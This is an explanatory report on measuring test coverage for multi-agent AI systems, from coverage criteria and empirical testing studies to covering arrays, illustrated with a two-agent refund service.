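# Test coverage for configurable multi-agent AI deployments: what it can measure and how to report it

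## What is test coverage, and why is it hard to define for a team of AI agents?

Test coverage is a measure of how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. It is a fraction. Somebody declares a finite set of things to test, runs the tests, and counts how many of those things at least one test reached:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{obligations exercised}}{\text{obligations declared}}$$

Test coverage is the fraction of items in a set that the tests exercise. Each item, such as a line of a program or a pair of settings, is called an obligation. The coverage criterion is the rule that determines which items belong in the set and what counts as exercising one. Software engineers have long measured coverage on ordinary code, and researchers are now applying it to AI agents. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) defines coverage this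 way for systems of several agents and sets it to 100% when the set is empty. A system with no forbidden tools therefore has 100% coverage of forbidden tools.

That quirk points to something general. A team can raise the fraction by testing more, and it can also raise it by declaring less.

### A five-line program

Suppose a shop refunds the full price of anything that comes back within 30 days.

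```
1  def refund(price, days):
2      amount = 0
3      if days <= 30:
4          amount = price
5      return amount
```

In statement coverage, each statement is an obligation, and here each line contains one statement. The test `refund(50, 10)` runs all five lines, so statement coverage is 5/5, or 100%. In branch coverage, each outcome of each decision is an obligation. The `if` on line 3 can be true or false, which gives two obligations, and the test exercises only the true one, so branch coverage is 1/2, or 50%. Adding a second test, `refund(50, 45)`, which skips line 4, raises branch coverage to 100%.

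So the same single test scores 100% or 50% depending on the criterion, and a coverage percentage without its criterion means very little.

Neither number measures whether the answer was right, because coverage measures only what the tests run. If line 4 mistakenly read `amount = price * 2`, the two tests would still run every line and both branches, but the shop would pay out 100 for a 50 item. Catching the mistake requires an oracle, which compares the output with what it should have been. The oracle can be a rule, a person or another model. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, describes testing as both running a system under selected conditions and comparing what it does with an expected outcome.

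Even with a perfect oracle, tests that reach full coverage can miss a fault. Suppose the shop's real refund window is 14 days, but somebody typed 30. The first test returns 50, which is correct for day 10, and the second returns 0, which is correct for day 45. Coverage is full and every check passes, but a customer who asks for a refund on day 20 gets one, against the shop's policy. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge the same limit in their own measure for agents, saying that full coverage shows that tests exercised the declared structure but doesn't guarantee correct or safe behaviour.

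Coverage can show which parts of the code the tests could not have checked. If no test ran line 4, the tests cannot have found any fault in it.

### Agents, harnesses and configurations

An agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools and act on the results. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that looks up an order or sends an email. The prompt is the set of written instructions that describe the model's job and how to do it.

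The loop is ordinary software, which this report calls the harness. It sends the model the prompt and the conversation so far, and the model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) uses the other common name, scaffold, and lists its parts as the control loop, the tool definitions, state management and the strategy for deciding what the model reads. Harnesses can be large, and the one for OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, has more than 196,000 lines of code, according to *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

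In a multi-agent system, each agent has a role and usually its own prompt and tools. Agents pass control or subtasks to one another, which is called delegation or a hand-off. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's running example is an airline customer-service system that OpenAI publishes as sample code. A triage agent with no tools reads the request, then hands the conversation to an agent that can look up answers to common questions or to one that can change a passenger's seat. Either agent can hand it back.

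The example for the rest of this report is a little simpler. A company runs a refund service with two agents. A coordinator reads the customer's message and delegates the case to a specialist, which looks up the order and, if it has the tools for it, pays the refund and emails the customer. The operator can change four things:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Coordinator model | A, B, C |
| Specialist model | A, B, C |
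| Prompt version | 1, 2, 3 |
| Tool set | read only; read and refund; read, refund and email |

A factor is one thing the operator can set, and a value is one of its settings. A configuration assigns one value to every factor, for instance coordinator A, specialist C, prompt 2, read only. Four factors with three values each make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 configurations. Each is a different system, though the company would describe them all as one product.

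Eighty-one configurations are few enough to test them all, and a company that can do so probably should. But the number grows quickly. Ten factors with three values each make 3 to the power 10, or 59,049 configurations. If a run (one execution of one configuration on one task) takes a minute, testing a single customer message on every configuration, one after another, takes 41 days. Software testers shorten such lists with a covering array, a much smaller set of configurations in which every pair of settings appears together at least once.

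Ten is a realistic number of factors. Rombaut compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and needed 12 dimensions to describe how they differ. One agent gave its model no tools to call, while another gave it 37 kinds of action. The agents used seven different strategies for shortening a conversation that had grown too long. Developers made most of these choices, and an operator may never be able to change them, but two deployments of "the same" agent can differ in any of them.

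### Where agents stop resembling programs

Ordinary software also has too many configurations to test. Agents add three difficulties of their own, and most of the later questions in this report come from them.

Many settings are open-ended. A tester can list models A, B and C and test each one, but prompts are free text. Versions 1, 2 and 3 are three of an unlimited number of possible prompts, and an operator who rewrites one sentence of version 2 creates an untested version 4. Even a small rewrite can matter. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which a slight change in a prompt's phrasing or order shifted a model's behaviour considerably. Tool sets can be open-ended too. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reports that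 in 127 of 157 open-source agent projects, plugins or similar extensions could give the model new tools to call. The customer's message, which does not appear in the table, can be anything. To calculate a coverage percentage, someone has to reduce these possibilities to a finite list. The percentage then describes only that list, and testing from the list cannot show how well it represents the deployment.

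Behaviour also varies from run to run. `refund(50, 10)` returns 50 every time, but the refund service, given the same message in the same configuration, might pay on one run and ask for an order number on the next. Developers can lower the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, but Hasan and colleagues cite work showing that outputs can still vary at a fixed low temperature. Not all of this variation is a fault. Hasan and colleagues imagine a home assistant whose user says it is too dark to read. The assistant could reasonably switch on the lights on one run and ask whether it should on another. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how teams that build such products evaluate them, notes earlier reports of the same test giving different results.

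The phrase "at least one test" in the definition of coverage means less for agents than for the five-line program. Running line 4 once with a given input shows what line 4 does with that input, but an agent configuration can produce different outcomes from the same input, and one run shows only one of them.

A standard way to remove the variation is to replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns a scripted reply, and check what the harness does with that reply. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) combines mocks with recorded traces of each execution and automatic checks on those traces. In its case studies, this method made tests easier to automate and the causes of failures faster to find. Mocking is a sensible way to test a harness, but a mocked test of the refund service gives identical results for models A, B and C because none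 of them is running. It therefore doesn't test either of the two model factors in the table.

The remaining difficulty is that much of an agent's behaviour is not written in code. In the five-line program, the 30-day rule is on line 3, and a coverage tool can record whether that line ran. In the refund service, the rule is a sentence in a prompt, and what happens to a customer on day 31 depends on how the model interprets it. The harness runs the same lines to send the prompt and receive the reply whether the model approves or refuses the refund. Swapping model A for model B can therefore change which customers get refunds without changing line coverage. In principle, a team could also run every line of the harness while testing only one configuration, the one with all three tools.

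Code coverage is still useful for agents, because harnesses have plenty of ordinary bugs and developers leave a lot of harness code untested. In ten large projects, Xiong and colleagues found that existing tests ran just under half the lines on average. But Ge and colleagues treat an agent's behaviour as the joint product of its programs, configuration and tool interfaces, and line coverage measures only the programs.

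### How developers test agents now

Developers of open-source agents do write tests. They write them mostly for the parts that behave like conventional software.

Hasan and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 test functions from 39 agent frameworks (the toolkits people build agents with) and about 111,000 from 439 applications built on them. They sorted random samples of 377 framework tests and 382 application tests by hand, according to which part of the agent each one tests. About 30% of the framework tests and 40% of the application tests covered tools and similar resources. In both groups, 5% or less covered the part that contains the model, and around 1% covered prompts. In older machine-learning projects, 24 to 30% of tests cover the model itself.

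One per cent of samples that size is about four test functions in each, so the exact share is uncertain, but it is small. Techniques made for varying output were just as rare. Only 1.1% of application tests used DeepEval, which has a second language model judge the first one's answer, and fewer than 1% of tests in either group fixed settings such as temperature to make the output repeatable. The developers' choice is understandable, because a test of a tool gives a clear pass or fail, while a test of a prompt may give a different result the next time it runs.

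These numbers are not necessarily evidence of neglect. Hasan and colleagues counted unit tests in Python files with conventional test names. They separate testing, which checks that a system still does what its developers intended as the code changes, from evaluation, which scores an agent's behaviour and performance. A team might examine its prompts thoroughly in evaluation scripts that their count would miss.

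Dai and colleagues looked more widely and found some of this. Of their 157 projects, 137 (87.3%) had conventional tests and 78 (49.7%) had some form of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial exercise. One of them, Google's Gemini command-line agent, has evaluations that check whether the agent delegates subtasks correctly, which is very close to what the refund service's coordinator would need. Only 8 projects (5.1%) had tests specifically for prompt injection and similar attacks, in which text planted in a web page or email takes over an agent's instructions. These figures show only whether a repository contains each kind of test, so a project with one small benchmark script counts the same as a project with hundreds of evaluation tasks. A project can also run all its tests on one model and one prompt version and still be counted in every category.

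Open-source repositories also provide only part of the evidence. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with teams for 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed systems. It found that 70% rely on prompting an off-the-shelf model without training its weights further. The prompt is the main thing those teams control, which makes the 1% look worse. The study also found that 74% depend mainly on people to judge whether the agent did well.

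People can be good oracles, and they may be the best ones for questions like whether a refusal was fair, but their judgment doesn't supply the denominator that a coverage figure needs. Suppose someone reads forty transcripts from the refund service and finds nothing wrong. Those runs may have come from forty configurations or from one, and they may not include a case where the specialist handed the customer back to the coordinator. Nobody can report what fraction the runs covered until someone lists what there was to exercise, such as the configurations and handoffs.

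## What would have to be counted?

A coverage figure for the refund service could refer to at least six different lists of obligations.

| Obligations | Who can list them | What exercises one | What 100% leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations | The operator, from the settings | A run of that configuration | Other messages, and other outcomes for the same message |
| Tasks and inputs | Testers, by sorting messages into kinds | A run on a message of that kind | Kinds of message nobody thought of |
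| Declared agents and links | Developers, from the design | An agent runs, calls a tool or hands over a case | Whether it should have done so |
| Harness code | A coverage tool, automatically | A test runs the line or branch | Anything the model decides |
| Courses of action | Nobody in advance; testers collect them from logs | A run follows that sequence of steps | Sequences that have yet to occur |
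| Requirements and hazards | Whoever owns the policy, and safety analysts | A run reaches the situation in question | Rules and dangers nobody wrote down |

The number of combinations to test is the number of configurations multiplied by the number of kinds of input. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US standards agency, treats combining settings and combining inputs as separate methods that testers can use together. If refund messages fall into 20 kinds, the 81 configurations give 81 × 20 = 1,620 pairs of configuration and message kind. A team that sends one message to every configuration has covered 100% of the configurations but 5% of the pairs.

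The easiest lists to produce are those a program can write. Kahani and Bagherzadeh derived 403 obligations from the agents, tools and hand-offs that their benchmark systems declare, and a coverage tool can list every line of a harness. But tests can score high on such a list and still miss many faults. Xiong and colleagues planted small artificial faults in harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the lines that interpret a tool request, and checked whether the projects' existing tests caught them. On average, the tests ran 44% of those lines and caught 34% of the faults. The tests for Kimi Code, the best-tested of the ten agents, ran 93% of the lines but caught only 71% of the faults. Across the projects, some faults went undetected in code that tests had run because no test checked the behaviour that the fault changed.

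The code that orchestrates agents' work, which is central to multi-agent systems, is also less thoroughly tested than the code that handles tool calls. In a sample of 700 decision points, tests had tried every outcome for 14% of those in orchestration, compared with 38% of those in tool handling. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*, a project with Virginia Tech, calls structural measures "terribly inadequate" for many problems in assuring autonomous systems and proposes measuring how much of the input space the tests cover.

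Courses of action are much closer to what the customer experiences. One refund run might look up the order and pay, while another looks it up, asks a question and refuses. Logging tools already record these sequences, but according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), developers rarely turn what they see in the logs into automated checks, and nobody has settled how to define coverage of the sequences.

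Requirements look more promising, because somebody has usually written a good part of the list already. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) took skills, which are reusable written instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task, and rewrote each testable instruction in the form "when this happens, the agent shall do that". A run covers the instruction if the "when" part occurs, and a separate verdict records whether the agent obeyed. In the refund service, a run in which a customer writes on day 45 covers the 30-day rule even if the specialist wrongly pays the refund.

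From 202 skills they obtained 4,283 such rules. Five combinations of agent and model, running the 87 tasks of an existing benchmark, each covered between 39% and 46% of the rules. Task success did not predict coverage well. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 53% of the tasks and covered 39% of the rules, while OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 33% and covered 44%. A language model judged which rules each run covered, and it disagreed with human reviewers in about 11% of sampled cases, so a gap of a few points between two agents probably means little. The finding that each combination left more than half the rules uncovered is more reliable.

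Reviewers still shaped that list by discarding some candidate rules, merging duplicates and splitting compound ones. And a list drawn from instructions includes only what somebody thought to put in them. If the refund prompt never mentions sending one customer's order details to another, someone has to identify that hazard in a separate analysis.

### Making open-ended settings countable

Testers get from free text and changing software to a number like 81 by choosing the factors, reducing each one to a few values and excluding combinations that cannot occur. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the result an input parameter model in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. Borazjany, Ghandehari and colleagues say in *An Input Space Modeling Methodology for Combinatorial Testing* that the effectiveness of combinatorial testing depends largely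 on the quality of this model.

For agents, Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *HEPTABENCH*, offer a usable starting list of factors. Their framework tests agents on calculations in high-energy physics, and it separates six things that evaluations often tangle together:

- **Task:** the objective, the right answer and the marking scheme.
- **Scaffolding:** the material an agent receives for that task, such as prompt text, data and worked recipes. (The word does not mean the harness here.)
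- **Model:** the exact version where the provider reveals it, and settings such as the reasoning mode.
- **Harness:** the control program, including its standing instructions.
- **Tools and skills:** the specialist capabilities added to the harness's own.
- **Provider:** the service through which the model runs.

Compared with this list, the refund table lacks factors for the provider and the harness version, and its "prompt version" may mix standing instructions with material for the particular case. It also needs two model factors where HEPTABench has one, because it has two agents. Six factors are not always enough. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) includes workflows and token budgets (limits on how much text the model may process) among the choices, and describes a system that picks a new configuration for each query. In a deployment like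 that, the settings can change between one customer and the next without the operator changing them.

Testers who reduce a factor to a few values assume equivalence, meaning that any value in a class should affect the system in the same way as any other. NIST's guide gives the example of a door-access program that takes the time in minutes, from 0 to 1440. The policy changes at 9 am and 5 pm, so 4:00 am and 7:03 am should be interchangeable. Eight values, mostly at or next to the boundaries, can then represent all 1,441.

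The guide recommends drawing the classes from the specification. A tester who works from the shop's 14-day policy will try day 15 and catch the mistyped window in the refund program.

NIST concedes that this ideal "may not always be achieved in practice". It also advises using no more than eight to ten values per factor to keep the number of tests manageable. The limit is sensible, but it gives testers a reason to merge values whether or not they behave alike.

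Excluding impossible combinations is more mechanical. Another of the guide's examples has 72 computer platforms, but 24 of them are impossible because Internet Explorer is available on only one of the three operating systems. In the refund service, if specialist model C could not call the email tool, 9 of the 81 configurations would be excluded. But testers can use the same mechanism to drop combinations they merely consider unnecessary. An operator can still select those combinations, and nobody reading the final percentage could tell that any had been dropped.

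### Do prompts and models fall into classes?

Treating prompt version 2 as one value works only if small rewordings of it behave alike.

Sometimes a reworded prompt does behave like the original. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a forecasting agent whose developers rephrased the tool-use policy in its prompt while keeping the instructions the same. Accuracy moved by at most 1.95 percentage points across three subject areas, in no consistent direction. (An average can stay still while individual answers change, so even this doesn't quite establish equivalence.)

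*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports much worse results from comparing two similar prompts, each asking for a ranked list of 20 genes from the same data. Depending on the model, the two lists ranged from almost identical to barely overlapping. The lists could differ even when each prompt gave very stable answers on its own, so a team that checked only for repeatability would have missed the problem. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, and some models may simply have followed that difference. The result still matters for testing, because an operator's small edits will often shift the emphasis too.

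Two wordings of a prompt can also be equivalent for one model but not for another. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) asked three models about health-related behaviour, using 224 profiles under two housing conditions, and checked whether a paraphrased prompt produced the same direction of change as the original. For overdoses, DeepSeek v3.2 matched on every profile and GPT-OSS-120B on 32%. For injecting drugs in public, DeepSeek matched on 75% and GPT-OSS on 99%. So a tester can justify treating prompts as equivalent only for the models and outcomes on which somebody has compared the wordings.

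Tan and colleagues count instructions instead of wordings, so they don't have to list an endless number of prompts. But rewording a prompt may change what the agent does even if the new version keeps every instruction and so leaves their list unchanged.

The same caution applies to tools. Menzo and colleagues found that adding tools for symbolic mathematics raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on eight physics problems from 8% to 79%, while GPT-5.5 succeeded every time without them. A tester who tested only GPT-5.5 could easily have concluded that the tools make no difference.

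Model names are too coarse to identify what was tested. Several companies may host the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with different context limits, safety layers and numerical precision. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of such services, concludes that "model name is not a sufficient operational unit". Even with one provider, what is behind a name can change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists changes that providers make to the weights, the way the system splits text into pieces, the default instructions and the software that runs the model. "Model A" in the refund table therefore means model A, from one provider, as it was on the day of the test.

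### One set of tests, five percentages

These choices greatly affect the final figure. Suppose the refund team has tested every combination of models and tool sets with prompt version 1, for a total of 27 configurations.

| How the team counts | Exercised | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a second provider, which nobody tested | 27 of 162 | 17% |
| Uses the original table | 27 of 81 | 33% |
| Treats prompts 1 and 2 as equivalent | 27 of 54 | 50% |
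| Counts single settings, not whole configurations | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| Treats all three prompts as equivalent | 27 of 27 | 100% |

The arithmetic is correct in each case. The 50% figure is fair if someone has compared prompts 1 and 2 on all three models and found no difference that matters. Otherwise, the team has gained 17 points only by counting the two prompts as one.

### AgentAssay's five measures

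An alternative to choosing one list is to use several and combine the scores. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing whether agents have got worse after a change, defines five measures. Three are plain fractions:

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{\text{tools called}}{\text{tools available}} \qquad C_{\text{boundary}} = \frac{\text{boundaries reached}}{\text{boundaries listed}} \qquad C_{\text{model}} = \frac{\text{models tested}}{\text{models to be supported}}$$

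A boundary here is an extreme value of something the agent passes to a tool, such as the smallest or largest refund.

Decision-path coverage concerns courses of action, which nobody can list in advance, so Bhardwaj estimates how many there are:

$$C_{\text{path}} = \frac{d}{d + f_1^2/(2f_2)}$$

Here *d* is the number of different sequences of actions and tool calls seen so far, *f*₁ is the number that appeared exactly once, and *f*₂ is the number that appeared exactly twice. The estimate comes from ecology, where seeing many species only once suggests that many others have not been seen at all. If the developers have drawn the agent's workflow as an explicit graph, they can instead count paths up to a chosen length.

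State coverage concerns the situations an agent gets into, meaning its place in the workflow, its stored data and its recent conversation. There is no limit to these, so testers group them into *n* simplified states and calculate

$$C_{\text{state}} = 1 - e^{-n/\lambda}$$

where λ is the number of states they expect for that type of agent. The score rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and never reaches 1.

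Suppose forty runs of the refund service gave these results:

| Measure | What the runs exercised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 2 of 3 tools (no run sent an email) | 0.67 |
| Path | 10 paths, 4 seen once and 2 seen twice, so an estimated 14 in all | 0.71 |
| State | 50 states, with λ set to 50 | 0.63 |
| Boundary | 2 of 4 boundaries | 0.50 |
| Model | 2 of 3 models | 0.67 |

The path score can fall when a team tests more, as Bhardwaj acknowledges. If a forty-first run takes a new path, *d* rises to 11 and *f*₁ to 5, so the estimated total rises to 17.25 and path coverage drops from 0.71 to 0.64. The state score depends heavily on λ. With the same fifty states, it is 0.86 if λ is 25 and 0.39 if λ is 100. Bhardwaj calls setting λ a chicken-and-egg problem, because a team has to test the agent to find out what λ should be.

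AgentAssay's total is the geometric mean of the five scores, which means multiplying them and taking the fifth root:

$$(0.67 \times 0.71 \times 0.63 \times 0.50 \times 0.67)^{1/5} \approx 0.63$$

An ordinary average would be almost the same, 0.64. But if the runs had reached no boundaries, the ordinary average would still be 0.54, while the geometric mean would be zero. The geometric mean is therefore better for a team that wants a single threshold for blocking a release, because excellent tool coverage can't make up for zero coverage on another measure.

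This protection is limited, though. Bhardwaj's example of a critical gap is a suite with full tool coverage and zero model coverage, but a single run on any supported model lifts the model score above zero, and the total can then obscure large gaps. Suppose the path, state and boundary scores stay as above, and one team calls all three tools on a single model while another calls only the order look-up on all three models. Both get a total of 0.60, even though the first team has never run two of its models and the second has never tested its agent paying a refund.

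In a multi-agent system, model coverage also has the problem that it counts a model as tested whichever agent used it. A team could try models A, B and C as the coordinator, keep A as the specialist throughout, and score 3 out of 3. The team would have tested only one model as the specialist, the role in which the choice of model matters most for paying refunds.

Bhardwaj expects suites that score higher on all five measures to find more faults, but the experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation. Until there are results, the total is a convenient summary, but its relationship to the number of faults found is unknown. Like any coverage figure, it also rises when a team stops declaring something it hasn't tested. If the refund team drops the untested model from the list it means to support, model coverage becomes 2 out of 2 and the total rises from 0.63 to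 0.68. That increase would be misleading unless the company had really withdrawn the model, so that operators could no longer select it.

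## How can a few configurations cover every pair of settings?

Some failures appear only when two particular settings are combined. Suppose specialist model C handles refunds well without the email tool, but when it has the tool, it tells customers their money is on the way before the payment has gone through. Models A and B never do this. A team that tests model C only with read-only tools, and the email tool only with model A, will miss this failure. To catch it, the team needs at least one test configuration that includes both model C and the email tool.

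Combinatorial interaction testing is a way of choosing configurations so that every pair of settings meets at least once, or every triple if the team can afford it. A *t*-way combination is one choice of values for *t* of the factors, so a pair is a 2-way combination. With *k* factors of *v* values each, the number of *t*-way combinations is

$$\binom{k}{t} \times v^t$$

The first term is the number of ways to pick *t* factors out of *k*. The refund service has 6 ways to pick two factors, each with 9 pairs of values, which makes 54 pairs. The same calculation for three factors gives 4 × 27 = 108 triples.

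A covering array is a list of configurations that includes all of these combinations. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) defines it as a table with one row per test and one column per factor. Whichever *t* columns you pick, every possible combination of their values appears in some row. The number *t* is the array's strength.

Each configuration of the refund service contains six pairs, so covering 54 pairs takes at least nine configurations, and nine are enough.

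### Nine rows for 81 configurations

Each factor has values numbered 0, 1 and 2. If the coordinator's number is *a* and the specialist's is *b*, the prompt's number is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 3, and the tool set's is the remainder when *a* + 2*b* is divided by 3. The nine choices of *a* and *b* give nine configurations.

| Row | Coordinator (*a*) | Specialist (*b*) | Prompt (*a* + *b*) | Tool set (*a* + 2*b*) |
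|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0) | A (0) | 1 (0) | read only (0) |
| 2 | A (0) | B (1) | 2 (1) | read, refund and email (2) |
| 3 | A (0) | C (2) | 3 (2) | read and refund (1) |
| 4 | B (1) | A (0) | 2 (1) | read and refund (1) |
| 5 | B (1) | B (1) | 3 (2) | read only (0) |
| 6 | B (1) | C (2) | 1 (0) | read, refund and email (2) |
| 7 | C (2) | A (0) | 3 (2) | read, refund and email (2) |
| 8 | C (2) | B (1) | 1 (0) | read and refund (1) |
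| 9 | C (2) | C (2) | 2 (1) | read only (0) |

Any two numbers in a row determine *a* and *b*, and therefore the whole row, so no two rows can have the same pair of numbers in the same two columns. The nine rows must then contain all nine possible pairs for any two columns, and the array covers all 54 pairs of settings. Row 6 pairs specialist C with the email tool.

If row 6 fails and the other eight pass, no setting is likely to be at fault alone, because each setting in row 6 also appears in two rows that passed. But each of the row's six pairs appears nowhere else, so any of them could be the cause. The team can rerun row 6 with one setting changed at a time to see which changes make the failure go away.

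Each row also contains four triples, none of them repeated, so the array covers 36 of 108 triples but only 9 of the 81 complete configurations. If a failure needs one particular triple, and every triple is equally likely to be the cause, the array has a one-in-three chance of including it. The array would miss a failure that needs specialist C, prompt version 2 and the email tool, because it combines specialist C with prompt version 2 only in row 9, where the tools are read-only. Even if the array includes the triple, the failure has to happen on the run the team makes, and the oracle has to detect it. Pairwise testing therefore assumes that most failures need only one or two settings, as studies of ordinary software have mostly found.

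### Why the list stays short

*The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) describes a test generator built at the telephone research company Bellcore and gives examples for larger systems. Thirteen factors with three values each make about 1.6 million configurations, but 15 tests cover every pair of settings. Forty such factors make about 12 billion billion configurations, and 21 tests are enough.

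A few rows can cover every pair of settings because a row with more factors contains more pairs. With 40 factors, a single row contains 780 pairs. The chance that a random row contains a particular pair is 1 in 9 whether the system has 4 factors or 40.

Sarkar and Colbourn turn this into a short proof. Fill *N* rows at random. Any given *t*-way combination is absent from one row with probability 1 − 1/*v*^*t*, so the expected number missing from all *N* rows is

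$$\binom{k}{t}\, v^t \left(1 - \frac{1}{v^t}\right)^N$$

Once this drops below 1, at least one way of filling the rows must leave nothing missing, because a table can't lack half a combination. Solving for *N* gives roughly

$$N \approx v^t \ln\left(\binom{k}{t}\, v^t\right)$$

The number of factors appears only inside the logarithm, so the number of rows grows slowly. For pairs of three-valued factors, the exact calculation gives 34 random rows for four factors and 76 for forty. Random rows often repeat pairs that are already covered, so careful construction needs far fewer, 9 and 21. Some growth is unavoidable, because two factors with identical columns would never take different values in the same row, and *N* rows allow only *v*^*N* different columns.

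Adding values to each factor increases the number of tests much more than adding factors does. Any two factors with *v* values each have *v*² pairs of values, and a test can cover only one of them, so at least *v*² tests are needed. In *SeqTG* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a generator covers all pairs for ten factors in 15 tests when each factor has three values, 44 when each has five and 151 when each has ten. Testing every configuration in the three-value case would take 59,049 tests.

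Higher strength requires more rows for a similar reason. To cover every triple, the rows with coordinator A must alone cover every pair of the other factors, and so must the rows with B and the rows with C. Each step up in strength therefore multiplies the minimum number of rows by at least *v*, the number of settings per factor. The refund service needs at least 27 rows to cover its triples. Exactly 27 are enough if they include every combination of the first three factors and the tool set's number in each row is the remainder when the sum of the other three numbers is divided by 3.

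Because extra factors add so few runs, a team can include things that people often leave out of the configuration table. With the 20 kinds of refund message as a fifth factor, covering every pair takes 60 runs, because each kind has to be tested with three values of every other factor. Covering every combination would take 1,620. The 60 runs test every kind of message with every model, prompt version and tool set, but not with every combination of them.

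### Building an array step by step

The formula behind the nine rows requires every setting to have the same number of options. A real deployment might have three models, seven prompts and two providers, so testers instead use a search program to find a small set of configurations that covers every pair.

The AETG program adds one test at a time. It starts with the setting that appears in the most uncovered pairs, puts the remaining factors in random order, and gives each one the value that forms the most new pairs with the values already chosen. It builds 50 candidates this way and keeps the one that covers the most new pairs. Cohen and colleagues prove that when each factor has *v* values, some test always covers at least 1/*v*² of the missing pairs, because a random test covers that share on average and the best test does at least as well. The program doesn't always find such a test, but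 in their experiments the number of tests still grew only logarithmically with the number of factors.

*IPOG*, by Lei, Kacker and colleagues, builds the set of configurations one factor at a time. It starts with every combination of values for the first *t* factors. For each new factor, it adds a value to the existing rows ("horizontal growth"), then adds new rows to cover any combinations still missing ("vertical growth").

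Suppose the refund company adds a second provider, so the operator can choose provider X or Y. The nine rows already cover every pair of settings among the other four factors. The operator can extend them by putting Y in rows 1, 2, 4 and 5 and X in the rest. This covers all but two of the 24 new pairs: coordinator C with Y and specialist C with Y. One more row with coordinator C, specialist C and provider Y covers both, and its prompt and tool set can be anything. The number of configurations doubles to 162, while the list grows from nine rows to ten.

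Both methods are greedy, meaning that they take the best next step without looking further ahead. This can lead to extra rows even in the refund service. Suppose an in-parameter-order program has the nine pairs of models and is adding prompts from the top, with rows 1 to 4 as in the table. At row 5, prompts 1 and 3 tie because each covers two new pairs. Prompt 3 leads to the perfect array, but after prompt 1, no choice for row 6 covers more than one new pair, and the program will eventually need extra rows. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, AETG covers four three-valued factors in 9 tests, IPOG in 12, and the widely used tools PICT and Jenny in 13.

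### When some settings cannot go together

Suppose the specialist must pay refunds itself under prompt version 3, which it can't do with read-only tools, and the settings page blocks that pair of settings. Nine of the 81 configurations contain the pair, so 72 configurations and 53 valid pairs remain. Qin and colleagues define a covering array for such cases as a list of valid configurations that covers every valid combination, so the team can still reach 100% by covering the 53 valid pairs.

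Row 5 now has to go. But it was also the only row with five perfectly valid pairs, and the eight rows left cover just 48 of 53. Two new rows repair the damage:

| Row | Coordinator | Specialist | Prompt | Tool set | Valid pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5a | B | B | 3 | read and refund | B with B; each B with prompt 3 |
| 5b | B | B | 1 | read only | Each B with read only |

That makes ten rows, the fewest possible. Nine rows would have to cover every combination of settings for the other five pairs of factors exactly once, and any nine rows that do this and include the eight valid combinations of prompt and tool set also include the forbidden one. Cohen and colleagues also needed ten tests for a telephone example of the same size, in which international calls to 800 numbers were impossible.

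Forbidden pairs can make the smallest array much harder to find. In *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) study factors that are either on or off. When no pairs are forbidden, an exact formula gives the minimum number of tests, which is six for ten factors. Forbidding some pairs makes the problem NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. For most teams, a list one or two tests longer than the minimum is fine.

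Rules can combine to forbid pairs that no single rule mentions. If prompt 3 works only with the email tool and specialist C can't use that tool, specialist C can never run with prompt 3. A team that leaves this pair in the denominator can't reach 100% coverage.

### Scoring tests that nobody designed as an array

Most teams already have tests and would rather measure their coverage than start again. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012) describes measures that work for any list of tests and can give very different results. One is the share of all two-factor value combinations that appear in the list. A stricter one is the share of factor pairs for which every combination of values appears. In the paper's small example, four tests of four on-off factors score 79% on the first measure and 33% on the second.

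Here is how some plausible test sets for the refund service score on the first measure, with nothing forbidden:

| Test set | Configurations | Pairs covered | Triples covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A default, then one setting changed at a time | 9 | 30 of 54 | 28 of 108 |
| Different configurations picked at random | 9 | about 36 | about 33 |
| The nine-row array | 9 | 54 | 36 |
| Everything with prompt version 1 | 27 | 36 | 54 |
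| The 27-row array for triples | 27 | 54 | 108 |

The first row keeps everything at its default except one setting, which is a natural way to compare models. This makes differences easy to explain, but no configuration combines two non-default settings. The fourth row shows the team from the earlier example, which ran three times as many configurations as the nine-row array but covered a third fewer pairs. It scores 50% on the stricter measure because every factor pair involving the prompt is incomplete.

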